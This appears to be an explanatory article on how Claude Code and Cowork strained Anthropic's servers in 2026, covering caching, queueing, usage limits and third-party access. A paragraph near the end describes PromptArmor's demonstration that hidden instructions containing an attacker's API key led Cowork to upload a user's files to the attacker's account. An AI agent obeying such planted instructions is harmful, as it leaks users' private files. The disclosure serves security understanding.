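# Claude Code, Cowork and the strain on Anthropic's servers in 2026

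## The report of January 2026 and the products it concerned

Claude Code and Cowork are software agents from Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude language models. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file search, reads the result and picks the next step until it has finished the task. Claude Code is mainly for programmers, and Cowork is mainly for people with office and file work. For both products, the model runs on servers that Anthropic has to provide.

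On 15 January 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz opened *AI #151*, his weekly round-up of AI news, by reporting that Claude Code and Cowork were "growing so much that it is overwhelming Anthropic's servers". He wrote that the two products had for weeks made up a large portion of what was newsworthy in AI, and that he would, at least for now, cover them in separate updates instead of the weekly issue.

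Mowshowitz is a commentator who quotes many other people's posts and adds his own judgement. His sentence about the servers appeared in the summary that opens an issue, and he gave no count of users, requests or errors with it. He was also an enthusiastic customer. In a follow-up post, *Claude Codes #3*, he wrote that he had essentially moved to Claude Code for everything except pure chat. He had not tried Cowork, partly because it ran only on Macs.

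His account of the news is easy to believe, since he was describing his own selection. A week earlier, he had subtitled *AI #150* "While Claude Codes" and postponed full coverage of a new Claude Code version to a separate post. These updates became a numbered series, which by *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* also covered Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent.

His sentence about the servers needs more care because it combines an observation, that the service was struggling, with an explanation, that the two products had outgrown it. In the follow-up he offered some support, a usage chart from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, though he granted that another event might be distorting the chart. He also passed on reports that the worst of an outage on 14 January came from Anthropic putting new software into operation, but he still held that demand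 was rising faster than Anthropic could add servers. The new software and the growth in demand may both have caused problems.

Cowork's part in the overload is doubtful because the product was only three days old when the newsletter appeared on 15 January. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company opened it on 12 January to subscribers on its Max plans, and only on Macs. Subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan got it on 16 January. So the "weeks" of news must have been mostly about Claude Code, and whatever load Cowork had added by then came from Mac owners on the most expensive individual plans. Mowshowitz remarked in *Claude Coworks*, his separate post on the product, that not many ordinary users had a $200 subscription.

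### What Claude Code and Cowork do

Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code describes a tool that reads a codebase (all of a program's source files), edits files and runs commands. Programmers can use it in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), a code editor, a desktop app or a browser.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical task, in which a programmer types "fix the authentication bug", meaning a bug in the part of the program that checks who a user is. Claude Code searches for the relevant files, reads several of them, makes matching edits across them and runs the project's tests. If the programmer wants, it also commits the changes, recording them in the project's history. When a test fails, the agent reads the error, changes the code and runs the tests again until they pass, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code* product page, so the number of rounds isn't known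 in advance.

Cowork grew out of what customers did with Claude Code. Anthropic wrote in *Cowork* (2026), the post that announced the new product, that developers had quickly begun to use the coding tool for almost everything else. A Cowork user gives Claude access to a folder and describes the result they want. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude makes a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots.

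In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes trying Cowork on launch day with a folder of unfinished blog posts. He asked Claude to look at the drafts from the past three months, check that he had not already published them and suggest which were closest to ready. Claude found 46 files, ran 44 web searches against his site and returned a short list. Willison called the response good, though one suggestion was a set of instructions that he had already published elsewhere and never meant for the blog.

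Willison answered "not a lot" when asked how Cowork differed from Claude Code. As far as he could tell, Cowork was the same agent with a less intimidating interface and a ready-made sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic agrees that the two products share foundations and used this as a selling point. *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), published by the news site Axios, reports the company's argument that software engineers would not trust Claude Code if its output needed constant cleaning up. But engineers' trust does not establish how well the agent handles other people's work, such as their expense receipts.

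The interface matters to people who do not program, though. Claude Code could already sort files or fill in spreadsheets, but Mowshowitz noted that its name and command line put people off. Cowork is a tab in the Claude desktop app, next to the ordinary chat. The user picks a folder and writes a request in plain language, and the app shows a list of steps with the technical commands mostly hidden. The user does not have to learn to use a terminal or set up the sandbox.

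Cowork also differs from chat. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* describes chat as a conversation that the user steers turn by turn, and Cowork as delegation, in which the user states a goal and comes back to finished work. Delegation carries risks that a chat about the same files would not. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if it misread an instruction, and that attackers might hide instructions in web content to change its plans (prompt injection). The company advised users to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison thought was unfair to ask of people who do not program.

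The January version handled files and ran commands on the user's computer, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one). Every decision about what to do next needed a response from a model on Anthropic's servers, so the product still added to the load on those servers.

Anthropic later made the products harder to tell apart. It released Cowork generally on 9 April 2026 and extended it to the web and phones from 7 July, with sessions that ran remotely and continued after the user closed the laptop. From 16 September it began to make Cowork's abilities available in every Claude conversation. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* now lists Cowork for all paid plans. Any measure of "Cowork use" late in the year would therefore cover a different product from the one Mowshowitz wrote about.

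### Tokens, computing power and subscriptions

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Training and inference both need compute, meaning specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A chip being used to train the next model can't serve customers at the same time, so a company can own a lot of compute and still have too little for inference.

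Developers pay by the token to use Claude through an API, an interface to which their own programs send requests. In January, Willison (2026) passed on an estimate from Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of Claude Code, that he used the equivalent of 4,400 typical queries a day, which would cost about $15 to $20 at API prices. Over 20 working days a month, that comes to between $300 and $400.

Individuals can pay a flat monthly price instead. In January 2026 the Pro plan cost $20, and the Max plan came in two versions at $100 and $200. If Couch's use fitted within a Max plan's limits, the subscription would have been much cheaper for him than the API. Mowshowitz called the subscription "a special deal", which Anthropic did not let customers use with other companies' software. The price gap explains why such customers would prefer to subscribe, but it does not prove that Anthropic lost money on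 them, because API prices are not Anthropic's costs.

Because subscribers pay a flat price, Anthropic limits their usage both per five-hour session and per week. As of December 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* promised five times Pro's usage per session for $100 and twenty times for $200. For short conversations with one of the lighter models, the company expected the $100 plan to allow at least 225 messages per session and the $200 plan at least 900. Both figures imply about 45 messages per session for Pro.

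The numbers were estimates that depended on the length of messages and conversations and on "Claude's current capacity". Anthropic also reserved the right to set other limits, such as weekly and monthly caps. Claude Code drew on the same allowance as chat. A message count is a poor guide to agent work, since Willison's single request set off 44 searches. In *Claude Coworks*, Mowshowitz quotes Tibor Blaho, who observed that Cowork used more of the allowance than regular chat.

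Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan* now lists a five-hour limit and a weekly limit that applies across all models. A burst of heavy use can exhaust the weekly allowance before the five-hour session resets. By November 2026 Anthropic had also changed its more expensive plans. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a single version at $100, with five times Pro's usage in both periods. For heavier users, Anthropic listed a newer plan, Ultra, with ten times Pro's weekly usage and, for verified accounts, no five-hour limit. Ultra's weekly multiple cannot be compared directly with the old $200 plan's "twenty times", which referred to usage per session.

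AI companies often describe their growth using run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in the previous eleven months. When sales are growing fast, the run rate is well above the company's revenue in any completed year. It is also only a loose guide to the load on servers, because a Pro subscriber who doubles their use but stays within the limits still pays $20.

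### What users mean when they say that Claude is down

Users complain that "Claude is down" in at least three situations, and the difference matters for any claim about overwhelmed servers. The first is an outage, when the service fails or slows badly for many people. Anthropic records these incidents on a public status page and sometimes publishes a postmortem explaining the cause. The second is when a subscriber reaches a usage limit and is locked out until a time shown on the screen, though the service may be working perfectly for everyone else. The third is when Claude responds without an error but the user finds its work worse than before.

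The error messages help to tell these apart. Anthropic's list of API error codes uses 500 for an unexpected fault inside its own systems, 429 for an account that has hit a rate limit, and 529 for an API that is temporarily overloaded, which can happen when traffic is high across all users. Only 529 points directly to the condition Mowshowitz described. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's error messages, a 529 error does not count against the user's allowance. Because the company tracks capacity separately for each model, switching to another model may let the user continue. Switching does not help a user who has used up a session or weekly limit that covers all models.

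The current version of Claude Code retries a temporary failure up to ten times, waiting longer each time, before it shows an error. A mild shortage of capacity may therefore look like slowness, and the errors that users see and post about are those that remain after the retries.

Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* states that "capacity constraints are not outages". When demand is high across the whole system, Claude may decline a message and ask the user to try again soon, which Anthropic regards as normal load management and does not report on the status page. This version of the article mentions the Ultra plan, so it dates from well after January 2026, and the earlier practice may have been different. It is also hard to reconcile with the Claude Code guide, which advises users with 529 errors to check the status page for capacity notices. Even so, the absence of reported incidents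 is weak evidence that there was enough capacity. Reported incidents don't prove a shortage either, because a faulty software release can cause one on a day of ordinary demand.

Complaints about worse answers are the hardest to check, because there is no error code and the cause may lie in the user's own session. One guide to Claude Code that Mowshowitz summarised in January advised filling only about 30% of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, because performance degrades after that. A programmer who works in one long conversation all day could therefore see answers get worse by the evening even if Anthropic had changed nothing. Showing that the company had changed or broken something requires a comparison on the same tasks over time or an admission in a postmortem.

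## How coding agents load a model provider's servers

One request to Claude Code usually leads to many calls to Anthropic's servers, and each call includes the whole conversation so far. Simon P. Couch (2026) describes the start of one session in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. Before he types anything, Claude Code already has nearly 20,000 tokens to send, mostly descriptions of the tools the model can use. He then asks it to familiarise itself with the folder that holds his website. Claude Code sends his message and the tool descriptions to the API, and the model replies with two tool calls, one to list the folder's contents and one to search for files of a certain type. Claude Code runs both on his laptop, adds the results to the conversation and sends all of it back. The model keeps replying with tool calls until it has read enough to write a summary. Couch estimates that his one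 short message leads to 5 or 10 very large queries.

Claude Code has to resend everything because the model keeps nothing between calls, as Wang, Lin and colleagues explain in *SMetric* (2026), a study of how to spread agents' calls across servers. In a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, users started only 13% of the model calls (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, 2026). The agent started the other 87% itself, typically when a tool had finished.

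### What a server does with each call

A server handles a call in two phases, prefill and then decode. During prefill, it processes the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it generates the rest one at a time, since each token depends on all the earlier ones. Decoding for one user at a time would leave most of a chip's computing power idle, so the server decodes a batch of answers together.

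The server also stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token in the conversation, and the model has to read them to generate each new token. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory. According to Wang and colleagues, a 128,000-token request to Qwen3-32B, an open model, needs about 32 gigabytes. The chips in their test cluster had 96 gigabytes each, so three such conversations would fill one chip, leaving no room for the model itself. Claude's design is proprietary, and its figures may be quite different.

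Memory therefore limits how many sessions a server can work on at once. According to *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026), the stored results of all active sessions must together fit into the memory left after the server has loaded the model. Each session needs more of that memory with every call. In the Claude Code logs the researchers collected from their own university lab, the median session lasted 36 minutes.

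When the sessions' results no longer all fit in fast memory, the server has to evict one session's results to make room for another's. It may need the evicted results again seconds later, and must then recompute them or fetch them from slower storage. Tiwari and colleagues call this thrashing, because the server spends more and more of its time restoring results it has evicted.

### What a prompt cache saves

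Each call in a session begins with the same text as the one before, so the server can reuse the stored results if it still has them. This reuse, called prompt caching, lets the server skip the prefill for that text and process only the new tokens at the end.

Suppose that a session starts with 10,000 tokens and makes 50 model calls, and that each call after the first adds 2,000 tokens, consisting of the model's last reply and a tool result. The second call sends 12,000 tokens, the third 14,000 and the fiftieth 108,000. Without caching, the servers process the sum of all 50 inputs:

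50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2,950,000 tokens.

With perfect caching, they process each token once, when it first appears:

10,000 + 49 × 2,000 = 108,000 tokens.

That is 27 times less, and the gap widens as sessions get longer. Doubling the session to 100 calls would nearly quadruple the total without caching, to 10,900,000 tokens, compared with only 208,000 with caching.

The example is invented, but its numbers are realistic. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 43 developers. They found that 95.7% of the input came from the cache, close to the 96% in the example. When a Claude Code conversation grew from one call to the next, it grew by about 1,700 tokens on average. Copilot sessions had a mean of 41 calls and a median of 15.

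Cached text still adds to the servers' work, because the model has to consult the whole stored conversation while it generates an answer. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy used by a typical Claude Code call with about 800 new tokens, 153,000 cached ones and a 389-token answer. At the low end of the paper's assumptions, consulting the cached tokens takes 3.7 watt-hours, and processing them afresh would take another 9.3. These figures are rough because the team could not measure Anthropic's hardware and had checked its energy model only on much shorter inputs.

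### What a cache miss costs

The saving disappears when the server no longer has the stored results. If that happens just before the fiftieth call of the example, the server must process all 108,000 tokens instead of the last 2,000. That one miss almost doubles the session's total, from 108,000 tokens to 214,000.

Counting tokens overstates the extra work somewhat, because a token at the end of a long conversation takes more work than one at the beginning. Wang and colleagues estimate the work of prefill as

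a × n + b × n × (L − n/2),

where n is the number of tokens to process, L is the length of the whole input, and a and b are constants that depend on the model. The first term is work that is the same for every token, and the second is the work of relating each token to those before it. On the fiftieth call, a miss multiplies the first term by 54 and the second by 27. The call therefore needs between 27 and 54 times its normal prefill work.

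Anthropic's API prices reflect the difference. For the Opus models, Zhu and colleagues list prices of $5 per million input tokens, $6.25 for input the server also writes to the cache, and $0.50 for input it reads from the cache. At those prices, the example session's input costs $14.75 without caching, $2.10 with perfect caching, and $2.71 with one cache miss on the last call.

Most cache misses happen after the user pauses. Zhu and colleagues found that the cache supplied 97.5% of the input when a tool result triggered the call, but 84.4% when a person did. Misses began to appear after pauses of more than five minutes. *TokTier* (2026), which reanalysed the same logs, puts the average cached share at 96% after less than a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. Copilot's cache emptied sooner and typically had almost nothing left after ten minutes. When a programmer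 returns to a long session after a lunch break of more than an hour, the servers therefore usually have to process most of the input again.

A provider could keep the results for longer, but paused sessions take up a lot of storage. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which includes a day's traffic from 35,037 coding-agent sessions, found that sessions spend far more time idle, with their results still stored, than working. Zhu and colleagues calculated that keeping results for an hour instead of a minute could raise the cached share from 85.4% to 98.6%, but the paused sessions would need about seven times as much storage.

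An agent can lose its cached results even without a pause. When a conversation nears the model's maximum length, the agent replaces the older part with a summary, and the cached results no longer match the text. Copilot did this in 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens. Bugs can have the same effect, and Anthropic had caching bugs in spring 2026.

Changing models also loses the cache, since one model can't use another's stored results. After a switch, Copilot's average cached share was 8%. Liu and colleagues found that most switches followed errors or rate limits. Anthropic advises users to try another model when one is overloaded. This may get the user an answer, but the second model has to process the whole conversation again, so a shortage on one model can create extra work for another.

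Cache misses are infrequent but cause much of the prefill work. Zhu and colleagues estimated that only about 12% of the tokens Anthropic's servers processed from scratch for Claude Code were new to the conversation. In principle, a cache that never lost anything could have supplied nearly all the rest.

### Measurements of real workloads

Researchers published several large measurements of agent traffic in 2026. Liu and colleagues studied a sample of Copilot's records from the first week of June, covering 3.2 million users in the United States. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers two weeks of records from an agent platform that runs on more than 10,000 chips at the Chinese company Ant Group. Zhu's and Vartziotis's teams used logs from users' computers. Those logs record how many tokens came from the cache, but the researchers had to infer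 what Anthropic's servers did to produce those numbers.

| Study | Traffic recorded | Typical model call | Input from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 760.5 million calls | 68,000 tokens in, 247 out | 98% in the median call |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ant Group's agent platform, 11.7 million calls | 70,000 in, 188 out | 98.1% in the median call |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, 357,161 calls | 119,000 cached and 875 new in, 214 out | 95.7% overall |
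| Vartziotis and colleagues | One engineer's Claude Code, 3,723 calls | 153,000 cached and 804 new in, 389 out | about 95% overall |

The studies agree well even though they cover different companies, models and kinds of user. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found much the same on a set of bug-repair tasks, where 96% of Claude Code's input came from the cache. None of the researchers had access to Anthropic's servers, and only Zhu's logs, which run from September 2025 to June 2026, clearly include January 2026. The studies are strong evidence of how coding agents generally behave, but they can't show how much spare capacity Anthropic had in a particular week.

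Liu and colleagues compare their figures with earlier studies of text chat, in which the median prompt was about 750 tokens. An agent's input is roughly 90 times as long, but when the cache works, only about 900 tokens of a typical call are new. The extra load comes from the number of calls, the memory that long conversations occupy and the occasional cache miss that sends 100,000 tokens or more through prefill again.

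A small share of sessions produces most of the work. On the Ant Group platform, the busiest 5% of sessions made 56% of the calls. In Copilot, about 9% of turns (a user's message and everything the agent does in response) fell into loops of failed tool calls and retries, with a median of 36 model calls. A provider's load can therefore rise quickly if some customers start giving their agents longer or harder tasks, even if the number of customers doesn't grow.

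Ant Group's platform also handles data analysis and office work, so it gives some indication of how Cowork might affect Anthropic's servers. Its typical call closely resembles Copilot's. But Zheng and colleagues don't give separate figures for office tasks, and the platform's users may not resemble the Mac owners who had Cowork in January.

### Couch's estimate of his own use

Couch's figure of 4,400 "typical queries" a day, which Willison passed on in January, is a comparison of electricity use, not a count of requests. Couch estimated that his Claude Code sessions used 1,300 watt-hours on a median day, and divided that by the 0.3 watt-hours that various sources give for an ordinary chatbot query. On such a day he spends a few hours running two or three sessions at a time. His median session had only 24 requests, 5 of them his own messages and 19 the results of tool calls, but they added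 up to 592,439 tokens.

Couch took the token counts from Claude Code's own logs, and his figure for the last month's API cost was within a dollar of a separate tool's. The $15 to $20 a day is therefore fairly reliable as an API price. The electricity estimate, which he called "napkin math", is much weaker. He started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for an older OpenAI model and assumed that energy use was proportional to Anthropic's prices, so he counted a cached token as using a tenth as much energy as a new one.

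Later work suggests that Couch's figure of 4,400 queries could plausibly be several times too low or too high. His median session comes to about 70 watt-hours per million tokens. Vartziotis and colleagues put the ten weeks of Claude Code use in their study at about 250 kilowatt-hours for nearly a billion tokens, or roughly 250 watt-hours per million. An established estimator that ignores input gave them only about 10. Nobody has validated either method on such long cached inputs. Even at the low end, Couch's use would be equivalent to hundreds of chatbot queries a day.

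### Why service fails suddenly near full load

A service that is nearly full can slow down drastically after a small rise in demand. The standard explanation uses the simplest kind of queue, in which a single server handles one job at a time in order of arrival. If S is the average time the server needs for a job, and ρ (the utilisation) is the fraction of the time that it is busy, then the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

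T = S / (1 − ρ).

A job takes on average 2 times S at 50% utilisation, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The time rises so steeply because jobs arrive at random, sometimes in clusters, and a server that is almost always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog before the next cluster. If a service runs at 90% and demand grows by a tenth, utilisation rises to 99% and the average time becomes ten times as long. After another 2% of growth, work arrives faster than the server can finish it, and the queue keeps growing.

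The formula assumes that jobs arrive independently, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, that the queue can be any length and that nobody gives up. Real providers spread calls over many chips, and a large pool can run closer to full before waiting times climb, although they then climb more steeply. Each chip works on a batch of calls, so users may first notice slower answers. A provider can also refuse calls, as Anthropic does with its 529 error, which keeps the queue short but causes failures that users can see. Agents also limit the load somewhat, because an agent generally can't send its next call until it has the answer to the last one.

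Other factors make an overload worse. Calls vary enormously in size, especially when some miss the cache. Claude Code automatically retries failed calls, which adds traffic when the servers are already overloaded. S also rises when servers run short of memory and evict stored results, because the average call then takes more work. A fall in the cached share from 96% to 92% doubles the input that the servers must process, from 4% to 8%. Each further eviction can delay other sessions long enough that their stored results are evicted too.

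Wang and colleagues replayed real agent traffic on a test cluster and measured useful output as the number of tokens the servers delivered on time. Once the cluster was saturated, every method they tested for distributing the calls delivered fewer of these tokens than it had at a lower load.

### Daily peaks and uneven load

Demand also changes over the day, and a provider needs enough chips for the busiest hours. Copilot's traffic peaked in the daytime at 4 to 5 times its baseline and fell overnight and at weekends. On the Ant Group platform, calls dropped to 17.6% of the daytime level on weekday nights, while the chips still drew 80% of their peak power.

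In the simple queue, a service that ran at 20% utilisation at night and 90% at midday, about the same swing as Copilot's, would take 1.25 times S at night and 10 times S at midday. Its average utilisation over the day might look comfortable even though users faced long waits around midday.

Anthropic's peaks may be flatter than Copilot's, since Liu's sample covers only the United States and Anthropic has customers in many time zones. Scheduled work flattens them too. Automated triggers started 36% of the tasks on the Ant Group platform, and those tasks were spread more evenly over the day than the ones people started. They were also lighter on average, so working hours still dominated the load.

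Even at a quiet hour, some servers can be overloaded while others have room. A program called a router, or load balancer, assigns each call to a server. For chat, it can pick the least busy one, but for agents it also has to account for where the session's stored results are, because a call sent to a different server may miss the cache. If the router always sends calls to the server that holds their cache, though, several long sessions can end up on the same server. One of Anthropic's faults in January 2026 was in load balancing.

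Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off by replaying traffic from Bailian, Alibaba's model-hosting platform, on a cluster with 32 copies of a model. Under Bailian's own method, which favours the cache, the busiest copy had 3.3 times the average load. Choosing servers by load alone reduced this to 1.5 times, but only 9% of the input was already in the chosen server's own memory, compared with 69% under Bailian's method. The load-only method stayed competitive only because servers could fetch the missing results from a large shared store. Without that store, a method that gave more weight to balance delivered 36% fewer tokens on time than Bailian's.

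An imbalance of 3.3 means that the busiest server is full when the cluster is at roughly 30% capacity. Calls sent to that server will be slow or will fail, and users whose sessions are on it can't tell that other servers have room. Adding chips helps only if the router sends work to them.

Wang and colleagues propose a compromise. Their method spreads new sessions evenly across servers, sends later calls to the server already handling their session, and moves a session when that server can't answer in time. In their tests with the shared store, it raised the cluster's peak output by 9 to 15% over the best existing method. The gain is useful, but demand growth of 3% a week would use it up in three to five weeks.

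## How demand grew from early 2025 to mid-January 2026

Claude Code began in September 2024 as a side project of Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic. Cherny later recalled that in late 2024 Claude still had trouble writing terminal commands correctly and could work for only seconds or minutes at a time (reprinted in Mowshowitz's *AI #149*). Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and opened it to the general public in May.

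Anthropic has published few figures for Claude Code alone, and most of them are for run-rate revenue. It put the run rate above $500 million in September 2025, when it also reported that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months, and at $1 billion in November, about six months after Claude Code's general release. About three months later, on 12 February 2026, Anthropic reported a run rate of more than $2.5 billion in a funding announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. The company said this was over twice the figure at the start of the year, which was therefore roughly $1.25 billion.

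### The weekly limits of summer 2025

Anthropic was already tightening limits on Claude Code by the summer of 2025. In late July it told subscribers that from 28 August they would have a weekly usage limit as well as the existing five-hour one, with a separate weekly limit for Opus 4, then its strongest model. A customer with the user name thebestmoshe posted the full email on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *Claude Code weekly rate limits*.

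In the email, Anthropic cited the "unprecedented growth" of Claude Code and said that two kinds of behaviour were reducing capacity for everyone. Some customers were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. Others were running Claude in the background day and night. In a public statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company called such uses remarkable and said it wanted to support them, but that a few were very expensive. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the models. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

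A five-hour limit does little to restrain someone who uses the service around the clock. A week contains 33 full five-hour windows. A person who works 40 hours fills about eight of them, while an agent that runs nonstop can fill all 33. A weekly cap can therefore restrict round-the-clock use without getting in the way of people who work office hours.

Anthropic told most subscribers on the $100 Max plan to expect 140 to 280 hours a week with Sonnet 4, its mid-range model, and 15 to 35 hours with Opus 4. For the $200 plan, VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* gives 240 to 480 hours with Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 with Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance was generous for anyone who ran one session at a time. The Opus allowance was much tighter and could run out before the end of a working week, even on the $200 plan.

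The $200 plan also became worse value. It cost twice as much as the $100 plan and allowed four times the usage per session, but over a week it allowed only about 1.7 times as many hours of Sonnet and between 1.1 and 1.6 times as many hours of Opus. These numbers were rough, and Anthropic warned that people with large codebases or several sessions running at once would reach the limits sooner.

Many customers objected. One Hacker News user said that a week was a long time to go without a tool he had come to depend on, and that 5% meant one user in twenty, when companies usually say such changes affect less than 1%. Others complained that Anthropic didn't show them how much of their allowance was left, so they couldn't plan their week and limited their use for fear of running out. Some suspected that Anthropic wanted this, but one commenter thought it more likely that the company had ranked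 a usage display below more important features.

One user also complained that the limits seemed to change. He tracked his usage and found that he sometimes hit the limit much earlier than usual, and he assumed that Anthropic was adjusting the limits to the load. When somebody compared this to visiting a gym at a busy hour, another user objected that gyms don't suspend members for a week for exercising too much at peak times.

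VentureBeat also reported complaints from developers that Anthropic was punishing many people for the actions of a few. One Hacker News user's experience gives some support to this. He ran a single session for about five hours a day, four days a week, never overnight, and had hit a limit only once. A tool that converts usage into API prices put his consumption at about $120 a day and $1,800 for the month so far, on a $200 subscription. He did not think of himself as an extreme user, but his daily figure was six to eight times Couch's.

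Cutting off the most extreme users may still have freed a lot of capacity. A small share of sessions made most of the calls on Ant Group's platform, and usage among Anthropic's subscribers may be just as uneven. But the weekly limits could do little about the growing number of ordinary full-time programmers whose usage, at API prices, was worth several times their subscription fee. The email also acknowledged "several reliability and performance issues" over the same period, so users were complaining about the service half a year before Mowshowitz wrote about it.

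### Opus 4.5 and the holidays

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, at a third of the API price of the previous Opus model. It also removed the separate Opus limit for subscribers who had access to the new model, and raised the overall limits on the Max plans so that customers got about as many Opus tokens as they had previously got Sonnet tokens. People who had saved Opus for difficult problems in the summer could now use it all day.

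From 25 to 31 December, Anthropic doubled the usage limits on its Pro and Max plans. Businesses use coding agents less when their staff are on holiday, so the company probably had idle chips that week. Subscribers with time off could try longer tasks than usual. When the offer ended, those who had got used to the doubled limits ran out after half as much work. Complaints about tight limits in the first days of January are therefore weak evidence of a new shortage.

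Meanwhile, well-known engineers were posting about what they had done with Claude Code. Cherny wrote that in 30 days he had completed 259 pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a project), adding 40,000 lines of code and removing 38,000. He said Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He also used Claude Code to control his home lighting system. It found the controllers on his network, looked up the manual online, told him which button to press to pair them, and turned his kitchen lights on and off.

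A senior engineer at Google said Claude Code had recreated a year's worth of work in an hour, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026). The comparison overstates what the tool did, because a large part of the year's work was most likely finding out what to build, and a team that already knows this can describe it in a few paragraphs. Cherny works for the company that sells Claude Code, and line counts are a poor measure of what software is worth.

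Cherny's remark that Claude now ran for "minutes, hours, and days at a time" mattered more for server load than the rest of his post. If thousands of readers tried to copy him over the holidays, they would have added far more load than the same number trying out a chatbot.

### The block on other companies' programs

In early January 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting requests from third-party programs that ran on Claude subscriptions. When a subscriber logs in, Claude Code receives an authorisation token (unrelated to the tokens of text that models read) and sends it with each request to prove that the request comes from a subscriber. Some third-party programs, including the open-source coding agent OpenCode, had used the same token and imitated Claude Code so that subscribers could use them at the flat monthly price.

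Some people, including the programmer George Hotz, claimed that Anthropic had cut off services such as OpenRouter from Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz corrected this in his follow-up post, explaining that anyone could still use the model through the API if they paid by the token.

Anthropic's main reason was that its terms of service had always forbidden this use of a subscription. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, added that the imitating programs produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends back, which made it hard for Anthropic to help when their users ran into limits or lost their accounts. Neither reason involved a shortage of servers. Mowshowitz plausibly inferred that Anthropic had tolerated the loophole for a while, probably at a loss, and closed it once demand was growing faster than the company could add servers.

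The developers mostly complained that Anthropic had tolerated the practice and then ended it abruptly, with a poor explanation. Mowshowitz agreed that the company should have communicated better. Marcos Nils, another developer, granted that Anthropic could have handled the enforcement better but denied that it had deceived anyone. He thought the makers of these programs knew they were breaking the terms.

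After the block, Thorsten Ball wrote in *Joy and Curiosity #69* that a lot of people had realised for the first time that $200 a month "isn't the real price of these tokens". He had assumed everybody knew the subscriptions were heavily subsidised. Ball works on a competing coding agent, so he has an interest in making this point, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what the tokens cost it. But a Claude subscriber who had used $1,800 worth of tokens at API prices would now have to pay that amount, rather than the subscription price, for the same use in OpenCode.

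The block also makes it harder to interpret the OpenRouter chart that Mowshowitz had offered as evidence of surging use. Someone who had used OpenCode with a subscription and switched to paying by the token through OpenRouter would appear in the chart as new demand, even if they did the same work as before. Mowshowitz guessed that this effect was small. Morgan Stanley told investors at about the same time that token use on OpenRouter was "going vertical", but that claim rests on the same service's data, so it isn't independent evidence.

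### Cowork's launch and reception

Cherny told Nolan that his team had built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely by using Claude Code. Many people found that speed more impressive than the product, which was still rough. Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, was pleased that Cowork could read a folder of small programs he had built over a year with Claude Code and use them in eleven steps. But it was slow, crashed twice on startup and changed the authorisation settings of his Claude Code installation. Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought Cowork was probably better for many users because of its interface. He stayed with Claude Code for his own work, where the same model seemed more capable, but expected to switch to Cowork or something like it within 6 to 12 months.

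Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use Cowork to steal files. Cowork lets the agent send data only to a short list of internet addresses, so that hidden instructions in a document can't make it send private files to a stranger. But as Willison explained, the list included Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor's hidden instructions contained the attacker's API key and told Claude to use it to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Separately, after a user accidentally deleted files, Anthropic made Cowork ask for permission before every deletion.

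Anthropic extended Cowork to the $20 Pro plan on 16 January, two days after the 14 January outage. If it had believed that Cowork was bringing down its servers, it would have had good reason to wait. But Pro subscribers had only a fifth of the session allowance of those on the $100 plan, so each new user could add only limited load.

There is little direct evidence that Cowork strained the servers. In its note, Morgan Stanley mentioned anecdotes that the launch had increased usage enough to crash Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz took this from a summary of the note by a social media account that covers financial news.

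### How much of the AI news was about the two products

Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Code and Cowork had been "a large portion" of the newsworthy items. His newsletters support that description, though they don't show that the two products dominated the news. *AI #149*, published on 1 January, had a section on Claude Code but also covered job losses, deepfakes, forecasts of superintelligence and opinion polls on regulation. A week later he saved his Claude Code material for a separate post.

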